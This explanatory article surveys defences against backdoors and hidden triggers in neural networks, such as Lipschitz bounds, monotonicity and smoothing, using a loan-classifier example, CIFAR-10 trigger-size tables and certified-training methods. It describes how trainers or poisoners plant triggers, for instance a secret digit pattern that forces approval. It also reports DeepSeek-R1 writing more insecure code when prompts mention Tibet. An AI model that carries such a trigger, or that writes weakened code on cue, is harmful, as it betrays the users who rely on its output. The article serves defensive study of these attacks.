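# Lipschitz, monotonicity and smoothing constraints as defences against hidden triggers in neural networks

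## Hidden triggers and the kinds of limit one can put on a model

A hidden trigger is an input pattern that makes a machine-learning model behave in a way it otherwise does not. A trigger planted on purpose is usually called a backdoor or trojan. One defence is to search for triggers. Another is to put a mathematical limit on the model, such as a cap on how quickly its output can change with its input, so that whole classes of trigger cannot work even if nobody finds them.

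*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The company builds in an extra rule that approves any profile whose least significant digits form a secret pattern. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which might advise them to ask for £10,000.37 instead of £10,000.00.

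The bank tests the classifier by running it on customer records it has held back and counting the errors. Suppose the trigger pattern fixes twenty binary digits spread over the profile, so that an ordinary profile matches by chance about once in a million. A test set of 10,000 customers then has roughly a 1% chance of containing a match, and even that match would add only one error, and only if the customer deserved a refusal. The test is therefore unlikely to reveal the trigger, because it measures average accuracy over ordinary customers, who almost never match the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide such a mechanism from any efficient inspection, which is a good reason to want defences that do not depend on finding it.

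### Where triggers come from

The loan company is a dishonest trainer. It controls the weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model, and does not need to alter the training data. In one of the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an audit of the data would not reveal the tampering.

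A data poisoner has less power, because he alters only training examples or labels, and somebody else trains the model in good faith. Even so, in the attacks that *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers, where the attacker can reach all of the training data, the trigger usually works more than 95% of the time, while the model handles clean inputs much as a clean model would. Training a model in-house does not remove the risk. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out that modern training sets are too large for anyone to check every example, and that researchers have already demonstrated poisoning of data collected from the web.

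A model can have triggers that nobody planted. If it has mostly seen cows on grass, it may learn to rely on the grass, and anyone who notices can exploit the shortcut. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for counterparts to the known kinds of planted trigger in models with clean data and standard training, and found them for most kinds. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes the same problem in models that process program code and attributes it to accidental correlations in the data.

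It is harder to say how common these unplanted switches are. In most of the TrojAI test rounds that Reese and colleagues analysed, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were mistaken for backdoored ones by at least half of the competing detection teams. Reese and colleagues call these models "natural vulnerability candidates" and leave open whether any of them contains a vulnerability. The percentages therefore measure how many clean models looked suspicious, which may partly reflect flaws in the detectors.

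A widely used product may have a hidden trigger, though the evidence all comes from one vendor's tests. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model (Underhill, 2025, *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*). According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the model wrote secure code for handling payments until the prompt mentioned that the client was a financial institution based in Tibet. It then wrote secret values directly into the code, used an insecure method to read user data, and produced invalid PHP. With a different phrase, about an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of vulnerable answers rose to 27.2%, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. The phrase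 therefore made serious flaws more likely, but most answers were still free of them. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this deliberately, and guesses that it is a side effect of political training.

A trigger's origin determines which guarantees are available. Against a poisoner, the defender still runs the training and can choose a procedure whose result cannot depend much on any small group of examples. That guarantee gives no protection against a dishonest trainer, who may never have run the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that the training ran as agreed, but these would also have to cover the random numbers used, and they help much less when the customer is buying expertise as well as computing power. The guarantee also doesn't help with a trigger that nobody planted, because there are no altered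 examples whose influence the procedure could limit. Limits on the finished model can apply in all three cases, provided that the defender can verify them or impose them when running the model.

### The terms, in small numbers

Any such limit needs a measure of how large an input change is, and a norm provides one. Suppose a simplified loan model has two inputs, income and requested amount, both in thousands of pounds, and a customer raises the first by 3 and the second by 4. The Euclidean length of the change (l2) is 5, the largest single change (l-infinity) is 4, and the number of entries changed (l0) is 2. Strictly speaking, l0 is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one. The choice of norm greatly affects which changes count as small. For example, a change of 1,000 in one entry has size 1 in l0 and size 1,000 in l2.

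Formal definitions of a backdoor differ in how they limit the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues require the triggered input to lie within a maximum distance of the original, measured in a fixed norm. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines a trigger as fixed values that overwrite a fixed set of input entries, whatever those entries held before. This limits how many entries change, but not by how much. A guarantee that suits one definition can give no protection against triggers that fit the other.

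The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change. A function f has constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

For f(x) = 3x the constant is 3, so moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3. With two inputs a and b, the function 3a + 4b has constant 5 if input changes are measured in l2 and 7 if they are measured in l-infinity, so a Lipschitz constant means little unless one states the norms. In practice one works with an upper bound on the constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) stresses that the bound must be an upper one. An underestimate can make the guarantee false, whereas an overestimate only makes it weaker than it could be.

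A classifier's answer jumps from one class to another, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the limit therefore applies to the scores that determine the answer. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. If "approve" scores 2.0 and "refuse" scores 1.2, the margin is 0.8.

Margin and Lipschitz constant together give a distance within which the answer cannot change. Suppose the pair of scores has constant 1 in l2. An input change of size r then moves the pair by at most r. The most damaging way to use up that movement is to lower the top score and raise the other by r/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2·r. The answer is safe as long as √2·r stays below 0.8, so up to r ≈ 0.57. In general the distance is

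margin / (√2 · L).

Under the l-infinity norm, each score can move by the full L·r, so the divisor is 2L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) state the same result for other norms.

The argument just given is a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change under any alteration within a stated limit. The 0.57 is the certified radius at that input. To evaluate a whole model, researchers use certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius at least as large as a chosen limit. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test customers correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%.

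Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. A model that is confidently wrong about a customer will have a certificate for the wrong answer. The bank sees only the doctored profile, but it can still use the certificate because distance is the same in both directions. If the radius around the submitted profile is 0.57 and the customer moved 0.1 away from the honest profile, then the honest profile lies inside the radius and gets the same answer, so the trigger did not change the answer. When the margin is small, so is the radius, and the bank has to treat the answer as unprotected.

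Randomized smoothing replaces a model's answer with the average or majority answer over random alterations of the input or the training data. The model as delivered is called the base model, and the result is the smoothed model. Suppose a base model on whole numbers outputs 1 ("approve") at exactly 37 and 0 ("refuse") everywhere else, and we average it over the eleven whole numbers from x − 5 to x + 5. At 37 the average is 1/11, about 0.09, and the majority answer is "refuse". Moving x by one step replaces one of the eleven numbers, so the average can change by at most 1/11. This holds for any base model with outputs between 0 and 1, however erratic. Rose and Oprea (2026) give the same intuition in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, where they explain that averaging provides continuity even if the base model has none.

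A monotone model's score never falls when designated inputs rise. The function 2a − b is monotone in a but not in b. Wurm notes that regulators impose such rules in credit scoring, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Designers can build monotonicity into a model or check for it afterwards. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) certifies it on trained networks made of linear pieces by solving an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

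### Speed, direction and dependence on the data

These tools limit three different quantities, and a guarantee about one is easily mistaken for a guarantee about another. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output changes with the input, and smoothing over the input has a similar effect by other means. Monotonicity limits the direction of change but not its speed. A loan score that jumps from 0 to 100 when income passes £30,000 is monotone in income but has no finite Lipschitz constant. The sine function has Lipschitz constant 1 but is not monotone, because it repeatedly rises and falls. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) presents networks that are both Lipschitz and monotone by construction.

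The two kinds of limit work differently in the loan example. If the approval score may never rise with the requested amount, a model cannot refuse £10,000.00 and approve £10,000.37 for the same customer, however steeply its score changes. It can still refuse £10,000.00 and approve £9,999.63. The rule also doesn't cover a pattern in the customer's name, because no name is more or less than another.

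The remaining quantity is how much the trained model changes when its training data change. This is a property of the training procedure, so inspecting one trained model cannot reveal it. A procedure that outputs the average of 100 training values between 0 and 1 is insensitive, since replacing one value moves the result by at most 0.01. A procedure that gives every input the label of the first training example produces a model with Lipschitz constant 0, yet altering that one example can change all of the model's answers. Conversely, poisoning cannot affect a procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same very steep function, but nearly any small change to an input may change that function's output a lot.

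Rose and Oprea treat the training set and the run-time input as one joint input. They give the attacker four separate budgets, which limit how many training examples he may alter, how far he may move the features of each, how far he may move its label, and how far he may move the input at run time. The first three cover poisoning, and the last covers showing the trigger to the finished model. Many published certificates report a single number for only one of these budgets, so it helps to check which of the four a certificate allows for.

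### However the weights came about

The radius of 0.57 came from a margin and a Lipschitz constant, which are both properties of the finished model. The derivation does not use the training data, the trainer's intentions or the random numbers, so a certificate computed on the final model holds however its weights came about, whether a poisoner or a dishonest trainer planted the trigger or nobody did. Most of these certificates come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone altered at run time to fool a model without any planted mechanism. They also apply to backdoored inputs because they cover every change within the limit, including the ones that a secret rule responds to.

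If the loan model has a Lipschitz constant of 1 per thousand pounds, adding 37 pence to the requested amount can move the scores by at most 0.00037. The company's secret rule works only if those 37 pence move the scores across the whole margin. A model that obeys the bound therefore cannot contain such a rule, except for customers who were already very close to the decision boundary.

But the certificate covers only changes inside its limit. If the trigger is a pattern in the address, and the bank's encoding turns a new address into a jump of several units, a radius of 0.57 gives no protection, even though the customer edited only one field. A phrase such as "based in Tibet" is harder still to handle, since it is not obvious which norm would make it a small change to a prompt. A dishonest trainer can also plan around the limit. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that, when noise is added at run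 time, a trainer who knows how much noise will be added can prepare a trigger too large for it to neutralise. They propose setting the limit high enough that any larger change should be conspicuous, and catching those changes by other means. Whether that is possible depends on how large the triggers are and how much a customer can alter before anyone at the bank notices.

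## Measuring the trigger before choosing a constraint

Before choosing a constraint, a defender has to pick a norm and decide how large a trigger the constraint must exclude. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, criticise how researchers make these two choices. They examined 22 publications on robustness from three machine-learning conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one perturbation size. They also knew of no stated reason for the sizes in common use. A defender can't rely on these sizes, because they may be far smaller than the trigger.

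Image triggers are the easiest to measure. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32×32 pixels. Each of the 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the image has 3,072 values.

### Sizes of the common image triggers

A patch is a small block of pixels pasted over part of the image. *UNICORN* (2023), a paper on reconstructing triggers, uses a yellow square of 3×3 pixels in the upper right corner. The square replaces 27 entries (9 pixels in 3 colour channels), and each can change by at most 1, so the patch's l2 size is at most √27 ≈ 5.20. The actual size depends on what the patch covers. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so on a mid-grey background each entry changes by 0.5 and the size is 2.60. On a background of the same yellow, the size is 0. A defender who does not know the background has to plan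 for 5.20.

A trigger can also spread a small change over the whole image. Suppose every entry changes by eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The l-infinity size is then 8/255 ≈ 0.031, and the l2 size is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. *UNICORN* also lists a wave pattern of magnitude 20. If that means 20 of the 255 steps, its l2 size is about 3.07.

The trigger in what *DeBackdoor* (2025) calls a blended attack is a second picture laid faintly over the whole image. At 10% opacity, each value moves a tenth of the way towards the overlay's value, so no value changes by more than 0.1 and the l2 size of the trigger is at most 5.54. It reaches that maximum only if every image value is at one extreme of brightness and the overlay's value is at the other. If the two pictures typically differ by 0.4 per value, the size is about 2.2.

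A warp shifts parts of the image by a fraction of a pixel, and the size of the resulting change depends on the picture. Shifting a plain area changes nothing, but shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by half a pixel changes the entries along it by 0.5. If neighbouring entries typically differ by 0.1, a half-pixel shift changes each by about 0.05, for an l2 size of about 2.8. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* groups warps with other triggers that alter almost every pixel, and measures them in l2.

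Some triggers are much smaller. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) illustrates one that alters one colour channel in each of four pixels, with a total l2 size of 0.6, or a change of 0.3 per pixel. According to the same paper, a pattern spread over the whole image can succeed at an even smaller l2 size.

The last column of the table compares each l2 size with 36/255, or 0.141, a radius at which researchers commonly compare certificates for CIFAR-10.

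| Trigger on a 32×32 colour image | l2 size | l-infinity size | Pixels changed | l2 size as a multiple of 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, at most | 5.20 | 1 | 9 | 37 |
| Overlay at 10% opacity, at most | 5.54 | 0.10 | 1,024 | 39 |
| Wave of magnitude 20/255 | 3.07 | 0.078 | most | 22 |
| Half-pixel warp, typical difference 0.1 | 2.8 | up to 0.5 | nearly all | 20 |
| 8/255 in every entry | 1.74 | 0.031 | 1,024 | 12 |
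| Four entries changed by 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4 |

Which trigger is smaller depends on the norm. The patch is three times as large as the change of 8/255 in every entry when measured in l2, and 32 times as large in l-infinity. But the spread-out change alters 114 times as many pixels as the patch, and it is also larger in l1, the sum of all absolute changes, at 96 against 27. The l2 norm squares each change before adding, so a few large changes can outweigh many small ones. Turning a single pixel from black to white has an l2 size of √3 ≈ 1.73, almost the same as changing all 3,072 entries by 8/255.

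### The benchmark radius is smaller than any of these triggers

Recent work on Lipschitz-bounded networks, such as *LipNeXt* (2026), reports certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. These radii cannot be compared directly with an l-infinity limit such as 8/255, because an l2 radius limits the combined size of the change across all entries, while an l-infinity limit applies to each entry separately. An l2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness steps in a single entry, or about 0.65 of a step in every entry. A change of one step in every entry, which nobody would see, has an l2 size of 0.217 and falls outside that radius, which is 0.141 as a decimal.

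*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tests one CIFAR-10 model in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. The model classifies 81.6% of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 is 70.6%. Its accuracy falls to 21.0% under a particular attack that can change every entry by up to 8/255, and a stronger attack might lower it further. Someone who read only the 70.6% figure could badly overestimate the model's resistance to a faint trigger spread over the image.

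The benchmark radius also varies with the dataset for reasons unrelated to triggers. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses 1.58 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 36/255, which is eleven times smaller, for CIFAR-10. A good result at one size also doesn't predict a good result at another. Risse and colleagues compared four models trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, and the model with the lowest error under l-infinity changes of 1/255, at 38%, had the highest error under changes of 8/255, at 92%.

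Even a defender who knows the planted trigger exactly should not set the limit by that trigger alone, because other patterns can activate the same backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) studies these alternative triggers at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and reports that they stay below its visibility threshold at all three. If these budgets limit the change per entry, the largest permits an l2 size of up to 6.96 on a 32×32 image, which is larger than the patch's.

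### Why no sensitivity limit can exclude every trigger

It might seem that a defender could simply measure the largest trigger and lower the Lipschitz constant until that trigger has no effect. But the model also has to respond to legitimate differences between inputs. Suppose two legitimate inputs x and x′ lie at distance D, and the model must give them outputs that differ by G. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant,

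G = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ = L · D, and therefore L ≥ G/D.

Suppose the bank wants to refuse a customer who earns £30,000, with an approval score of 0, and to approve an otherwise identical customer who earns £34,000, with a score of 1. With income measured in thousands of pounds, D is 4 and G is 1, so L must be at least 0.25. Even at L = 0.25, the bound alone cannot exclude a trigger of size D that changes a score by G, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. The trigger need not involve income, because the bound depends only on the size of the change to the input. The bound still excludes the secret rule that responds to 37 pence.

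*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) similarly notes that if two training points of different classes lie very close together, any classifier that gets both right must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

The limit is tighter if the bank wants to stop a trigger from changing the decision. If the bank approves every score above 0.5, a score increase of slightly more than half of G is enough to turn a refusal into an approval, and an input change slightly larger than 2 can produce that increase. So the bank can exclude triggers only up to size D/2 for both customers.

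This half-distance rule holds for every classifier, whatever its Lipschitz constant. A customer who earns £32,000 is at distance 2 from both of the others, and the single answer the classifier gives for that income must be wrong for one of them. The bank can divide the distance unevenly, protecting one customer up to 3 and the other up to 1, but the two radii cannot add up to more than 4. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses the rule to calculate the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack. Two examples of different classes conflict when they are no more than twice the allowed change apart.

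A classifier can, in principle, reach this limit. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove it by constructing one. For two classes that are at least 2r apart, their score is

f(x) = (distance from x to the "refuse" class − distance from x to the "approve" class) / 2r.

On an "approve" input, the distance to the "approve" class is 0 and the distance to the "refuse" class is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. On a "refuse" input, the score is at most −1. If the input moves by s, each distance changes by at most s, so the score changes by at most 2s/(2r) = s/r. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/r, which equals G/D with G = 2 and D = 2r, and no change smaller than r can alter the sign of the score. However, this construction requires knowing the full extent of both classes, and a training set contains only a sample.

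The proof also shows why a small Lipschitz constant guarantees little by itself. Dividing every score by ten divides both L and G by ten but leaves the model's decisions unchanged. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that, under a mild technical condition, a function with constant 1 can reproduce the decisions of any two-class classifier. If a vendor advertises a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the buyer therefore cannot judge how much protection it gives without also knowing the margins.

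### How far apart real classes lie

Whether D/2 is large enough to matter depends on the data. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest l-infinity distance between images of different classes in several datasets. Between two training images, it was 0.212 for CIFAR-10, 0.737 for MNIST and 0.094 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Between a test image and a training image, it was 0.220, 0.812 and 0.110 respectively. All these distances were at least three times the size of the changes that researchers usually test. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness to such changes are compatible in principle, and that robust models lose accuracy in practice because of how they are trained.

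The SVHN figures exclude three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. For such a pair D is 0, and no model with a finite Lipschitz constant can match both labels. A defender who measures class separation should look at the closest pairs first, because a single labelling error can make the ceiling appear to be zero.

On CIFAR-10, a constraint could in principle exclude l-infinity changes of up to 0.106 (half of 0.212), or about 27 brightness steps per entry. This range includes the change of 8/255 and, just barely, the overlay at 10% opacity, but not the patch, which has an l-infinity size of 1.

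Risse and colleagues measured smallest distances in three norms, so both kinds of trigger can be compared with the ceiling. The table also includes German traffic signs, which they measured in the same 32×32 colour format.

| | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, at most | 1 | 5.20 | 27 |
| 8/255 in every entry | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| Half the smallest class distance, CIFAR-10 | 0.135 | 1.81 | 65 |
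| Half the smallest class distance, traffic signs | 0.035 | 0.45 | 16 |

On CIFAR-10, a limit in l-infinity or l2 could exclude only the spread-out change, and a limit in l1 could exclude only the patch. On traffic signs, only an l-infinity limit could exclude the spread-out change, and no limit in these three norms could exclude the patch for every image.

The CIFAR-10 result in l2 is fragile, because the 8/255 change has an l2 size of 1.74, only just below 1.81, which is half the smallest distance. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images, and adding more could reduce the smallest distance but not increase it. In l-infinity they found a smallest distance of 0.27, while Yang and colleagues found 0.212 in the whole training set. If the l2 distance shrank in the same proportion, half of it would be about 1.4, which is smaller than the 8/255 change.

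The smallest distance matters most to someone who wants a guarantee for every input. Someone who can accept a few exceptions may choose a larger radius, because very close pairs are rare. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) gives the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 as 0 for l2 changes of 1.0 and 2.0, although the best certified models of the time had errors of 0.6 and 0.8. The figure for 2.0 may not account for a handful of images, since Risse and colleagues found a pair only 3.61 apart, and changing each image by 2.0 can close a gap of up to 4.0.

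### Why the measured distances are optimistic

These measurements cover the images in a dataset, and a deployed model will receive others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution the images come from. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the classes themselves overlap once we allow for uncertainty about the distribution, and calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. Any such limit depends on the norm and the size of the change, so the 70.6% at an l2 radius of 36/255 does not refute it.

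People's judgements of altered images give more direct evidence, and they show that the true D is smaller than the dataset suggests. The MNIST separation of 0.737 suggests that l-infinity changes of up to 0.37 leave a digit's identity intact. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits by at most 0.3 per entry and asked people what they saw. More than 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 21% of the digits altered by an automated method and 26% of those edited by hand. When the limit was 0.4, the shares were 37% and 88%.

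Setting the limit above the true D/2 also does harm. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4, and its labels for the manually edited digits matched human labels only 12% of the time. It was certified to keep its original answer even after the edits had turned one digit into another. A defender who raises the limit to catch a large trigger may get a model that ignores real differences.

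Choosing a better size can't fully fix this, because the norms match human judgement poorly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows a photograph of a tennis ball with two alterations. One is nearly invisible and has an l2 size of 24.3. The other replaces the ball with a strawberry and has an l2 size of 23.2, so any l2 limit that covers the first also covers the second. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because one could use such a distance to classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

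Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, derive a more general impossibility result that applies to every classifier over the set of all possible images. For 32×32 colour images with 256 brightness levels, their formula implies that fewer than half of the images in a class can withstand every change of l2 size 2.1, provided the class contains no more than half of all possible images. The result's relevance to defenders is limited because almost all possible images are random static, and the photographs that matter to them could be among the exceptions.

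### A checklist before choosing a constraint

1. Which norm fits the trigger's shape? Pixel counts and l1 suit patches, and l-infinity suits faint changes spread over the image. If an attacker could use either, state a separate limit for each.

2. How large is the largest trigger to exclude, on the background where it changes the most? Compare it with half the smallest distance between legitimate inputs that need different answers. If it is larger, no constraint in that norm can exclude it for every input.

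3. Which inputs, and which parts of them, can carry the trigger? If a loan applicant can falsify only the requested amount, the bank need limit only the model's sensitivity to that field. The ceiling then comes from pairs of honest customers who differ in the amount alone. If such customers need scores of 0 and 1 only when their amounts differ by at least £20,000, the constant for that field can be as low as 0.05 per thousand pounds, even though income requires 0.25.

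4. Which change in the output counts as harm? It may be a different decision, a switch to one particular class, or a rise in a score. If a rise of 0.1 in the approval score is already harmful, a constant of 0.25 per thousand pounds excludes only triggers smaller than £400.

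## Training a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A defender who has chosen the l2 norm and a trigger size can train a network to have a known Lipschitz constant L. A single forward pass then gives both a prediction and a certified radius. Brau and colleagues divide the work into two tasks: keeping L small and known, and training the network to produce large margins.

### From a margin to a radius

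For a margin m, the certified radius is m/(√2·L), as the loan example showed for two scores. The formula also holds with more classes.

An input change δ moves the whole vector of scores by at most L·‖δ‖. This can narrow the gap between the top class and any one rival by at most √2 times as much, so

new gap ≥ m − √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

The gap to every rival stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than m/(√2·L), so no smaller change can alter the prediction.

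With L = 1 and m = 0.5, the radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. On a 32×32 colour image, this covers a change of 90 brightness steps in one entry or 1.6 steps in every entry. It does not cover the common triggers. A 3×3 patch has an l2 size of up to 5.20, about 15 times the radius, and a change of 8/255 in every entry has a size of 1.74, about five times the radius.

Protecting against the spread-out change would require a margin of √2 × 1.74 = 2.46, and protecting against the patch would require 7.35. The closest CIFAR-10 pair that Risse and colleagues found is 3.61 apart. A network with L = 1 can give both images a margin of at most 3.61/√2 = 2.55, which is just enough for the spread-out change but far too little for the patch.

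A large margin guarantees robustness only if the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues plot how the margin falls around one CIFAR-10 photograph in two networks. In ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, the margin is 10.2 at the photograph and reaches zero at a distance of about 0.07. The other network has L = 1 and a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24, so its answer is safe over more than three times the distance.

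### Bounding the network layer by layer

Computing the exact constant of a whole network is very hard, so researchers bound it through its layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁ × L₂. For a network of K layers,

L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant vector, which cancels when we subtract the outputs for two inputs. Its Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm is therefore the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. The network applies activation functions between the linear layers. These are simple nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and most of them have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

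The product is a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row still have constant 1, while the product is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The product equals the true constant only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most, which is rare in an ordinary network.

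Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve the length of every vector. Each one is a rotation or a reflection, with a spectral norm of 1. A product of orthogonal matrices also preserves length, so the product bound is exact. *LipNeXt* gives this tightness as the reason orthogonal matrices are central to certified networks.

Training without a constraint lets the Lipschitz bound grow quickly. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compare two small CIFAR-10 networks that both classify about 45% of images correctly. The unconstrained network has a bound of 7,618.8, and the network whose weights they constrained has a bound of 15.2, in a norm that rescales l2 by the width of each layer. As an attacker makes larger changes to the images, the constrained network stays more accurate than the other.

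### Ways to enforce the bound

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix W by its spectral norm. Programs usually estimate that norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector points in the direction W stretches most. The method is simple, but it shrinks every direction by the same factor. If W stretches three directions by 4, 1 and 0.1, the normalised matrix stretches them by 1, 0.25 and 0.025. If ten successive layers each shrink some direction to a quarter, only about a millionth of any difference in that direction survives, and the network can hardly use it to tell classes apart.

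Another method adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the weight matrix W departs from orthogonality. Brau and colleagues point out that training must then balance this penalty against classification accuracy, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal and the method does not guarantee a strict bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Most recent networks instead use a formula that can only produce suitable matrices. The Block Reflector Orthogonal layer of *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* is an example. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix V, which has fewer columns than rows, and the layer uses

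W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P projects vectors onto the span of V's columns. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P. Therefore W² = I − 4P + 4P² = I, and since W is also symmetric, it is orthogonal whatever values V takes during training. If V is the single column (1, 0), then W turns the vector (3, 4) into (−3, 4), and the length stays 5.

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image. Making the grid orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal, so BRONet, the network built from these layers, applies a Fourier transform. This turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and BRONet makes each of those matrices orthogonal.

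LipNeXt drops convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only when its grid of weights has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Each training step multiplies these matrices by a small rotation, which keeps them orthogonal apart from approximation errors. The program removes those errors after every pass through the training data. These simpler operations allowed the network to grow to two billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet's ImageNet version.

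### Why sorting replaces ReLU

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it discards differences between negative values. For example, it maps both (−1, 3) and (−2, 3) to (0, 3), so later layers cannot distinguish them. After many layers, the network's output changes much less with its input than the bound permits, and its margins are smaller than they could be.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposes an activation called GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups. The version with groups of two, also known as MaxMin, turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1) and (−2, 3) into (3, −2). The two vectors are 1 apart both before and after sorting.

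The absolute value |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, shows the effect on the bound. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has spectral norm √2, and the last layer adds the two results and also has norm √2. The product bound is therefore 2, so a certificate based on it would give half the true radius. A MaxMin network can start with (x, −x)/√2, sort the pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, subtract the second entry from the first, and divide by √2. This also gives |x|, but both linear layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1.

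ReLU can still work in a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input. The layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that networks of such residual layers can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 arbitrarily closely over a bounded set of inputs.

### Training for margin

With ordinary training, a network with L = 1 may give correct certificates with radii close to zero, so the training objective has to reward a larger margin. At L = 1, the benchmark radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 correspond to margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A common method subtracts a margin of this kind from the correct class's score during training, so that the loss becomes small only when that score exceeds the others by more than the amount subtracted. According to Brau and colleagues, one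 can tune this loss to raise certified accuracy at larger radii, but doing so lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

The network cannot give every image a large margin, because a small Lipschitz constant limits how complicated its scores can be. The logit annealing loss, which BRONet uses, therefore gives less weight to images that already have a large margin, so that training can improve the rest. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, this loss raises the median certified radius to 0.284, from 0.258 with the usual cross-entropy loss. The gain is useful by the benchmark's standards but small compared with a trigger of size 1.74.

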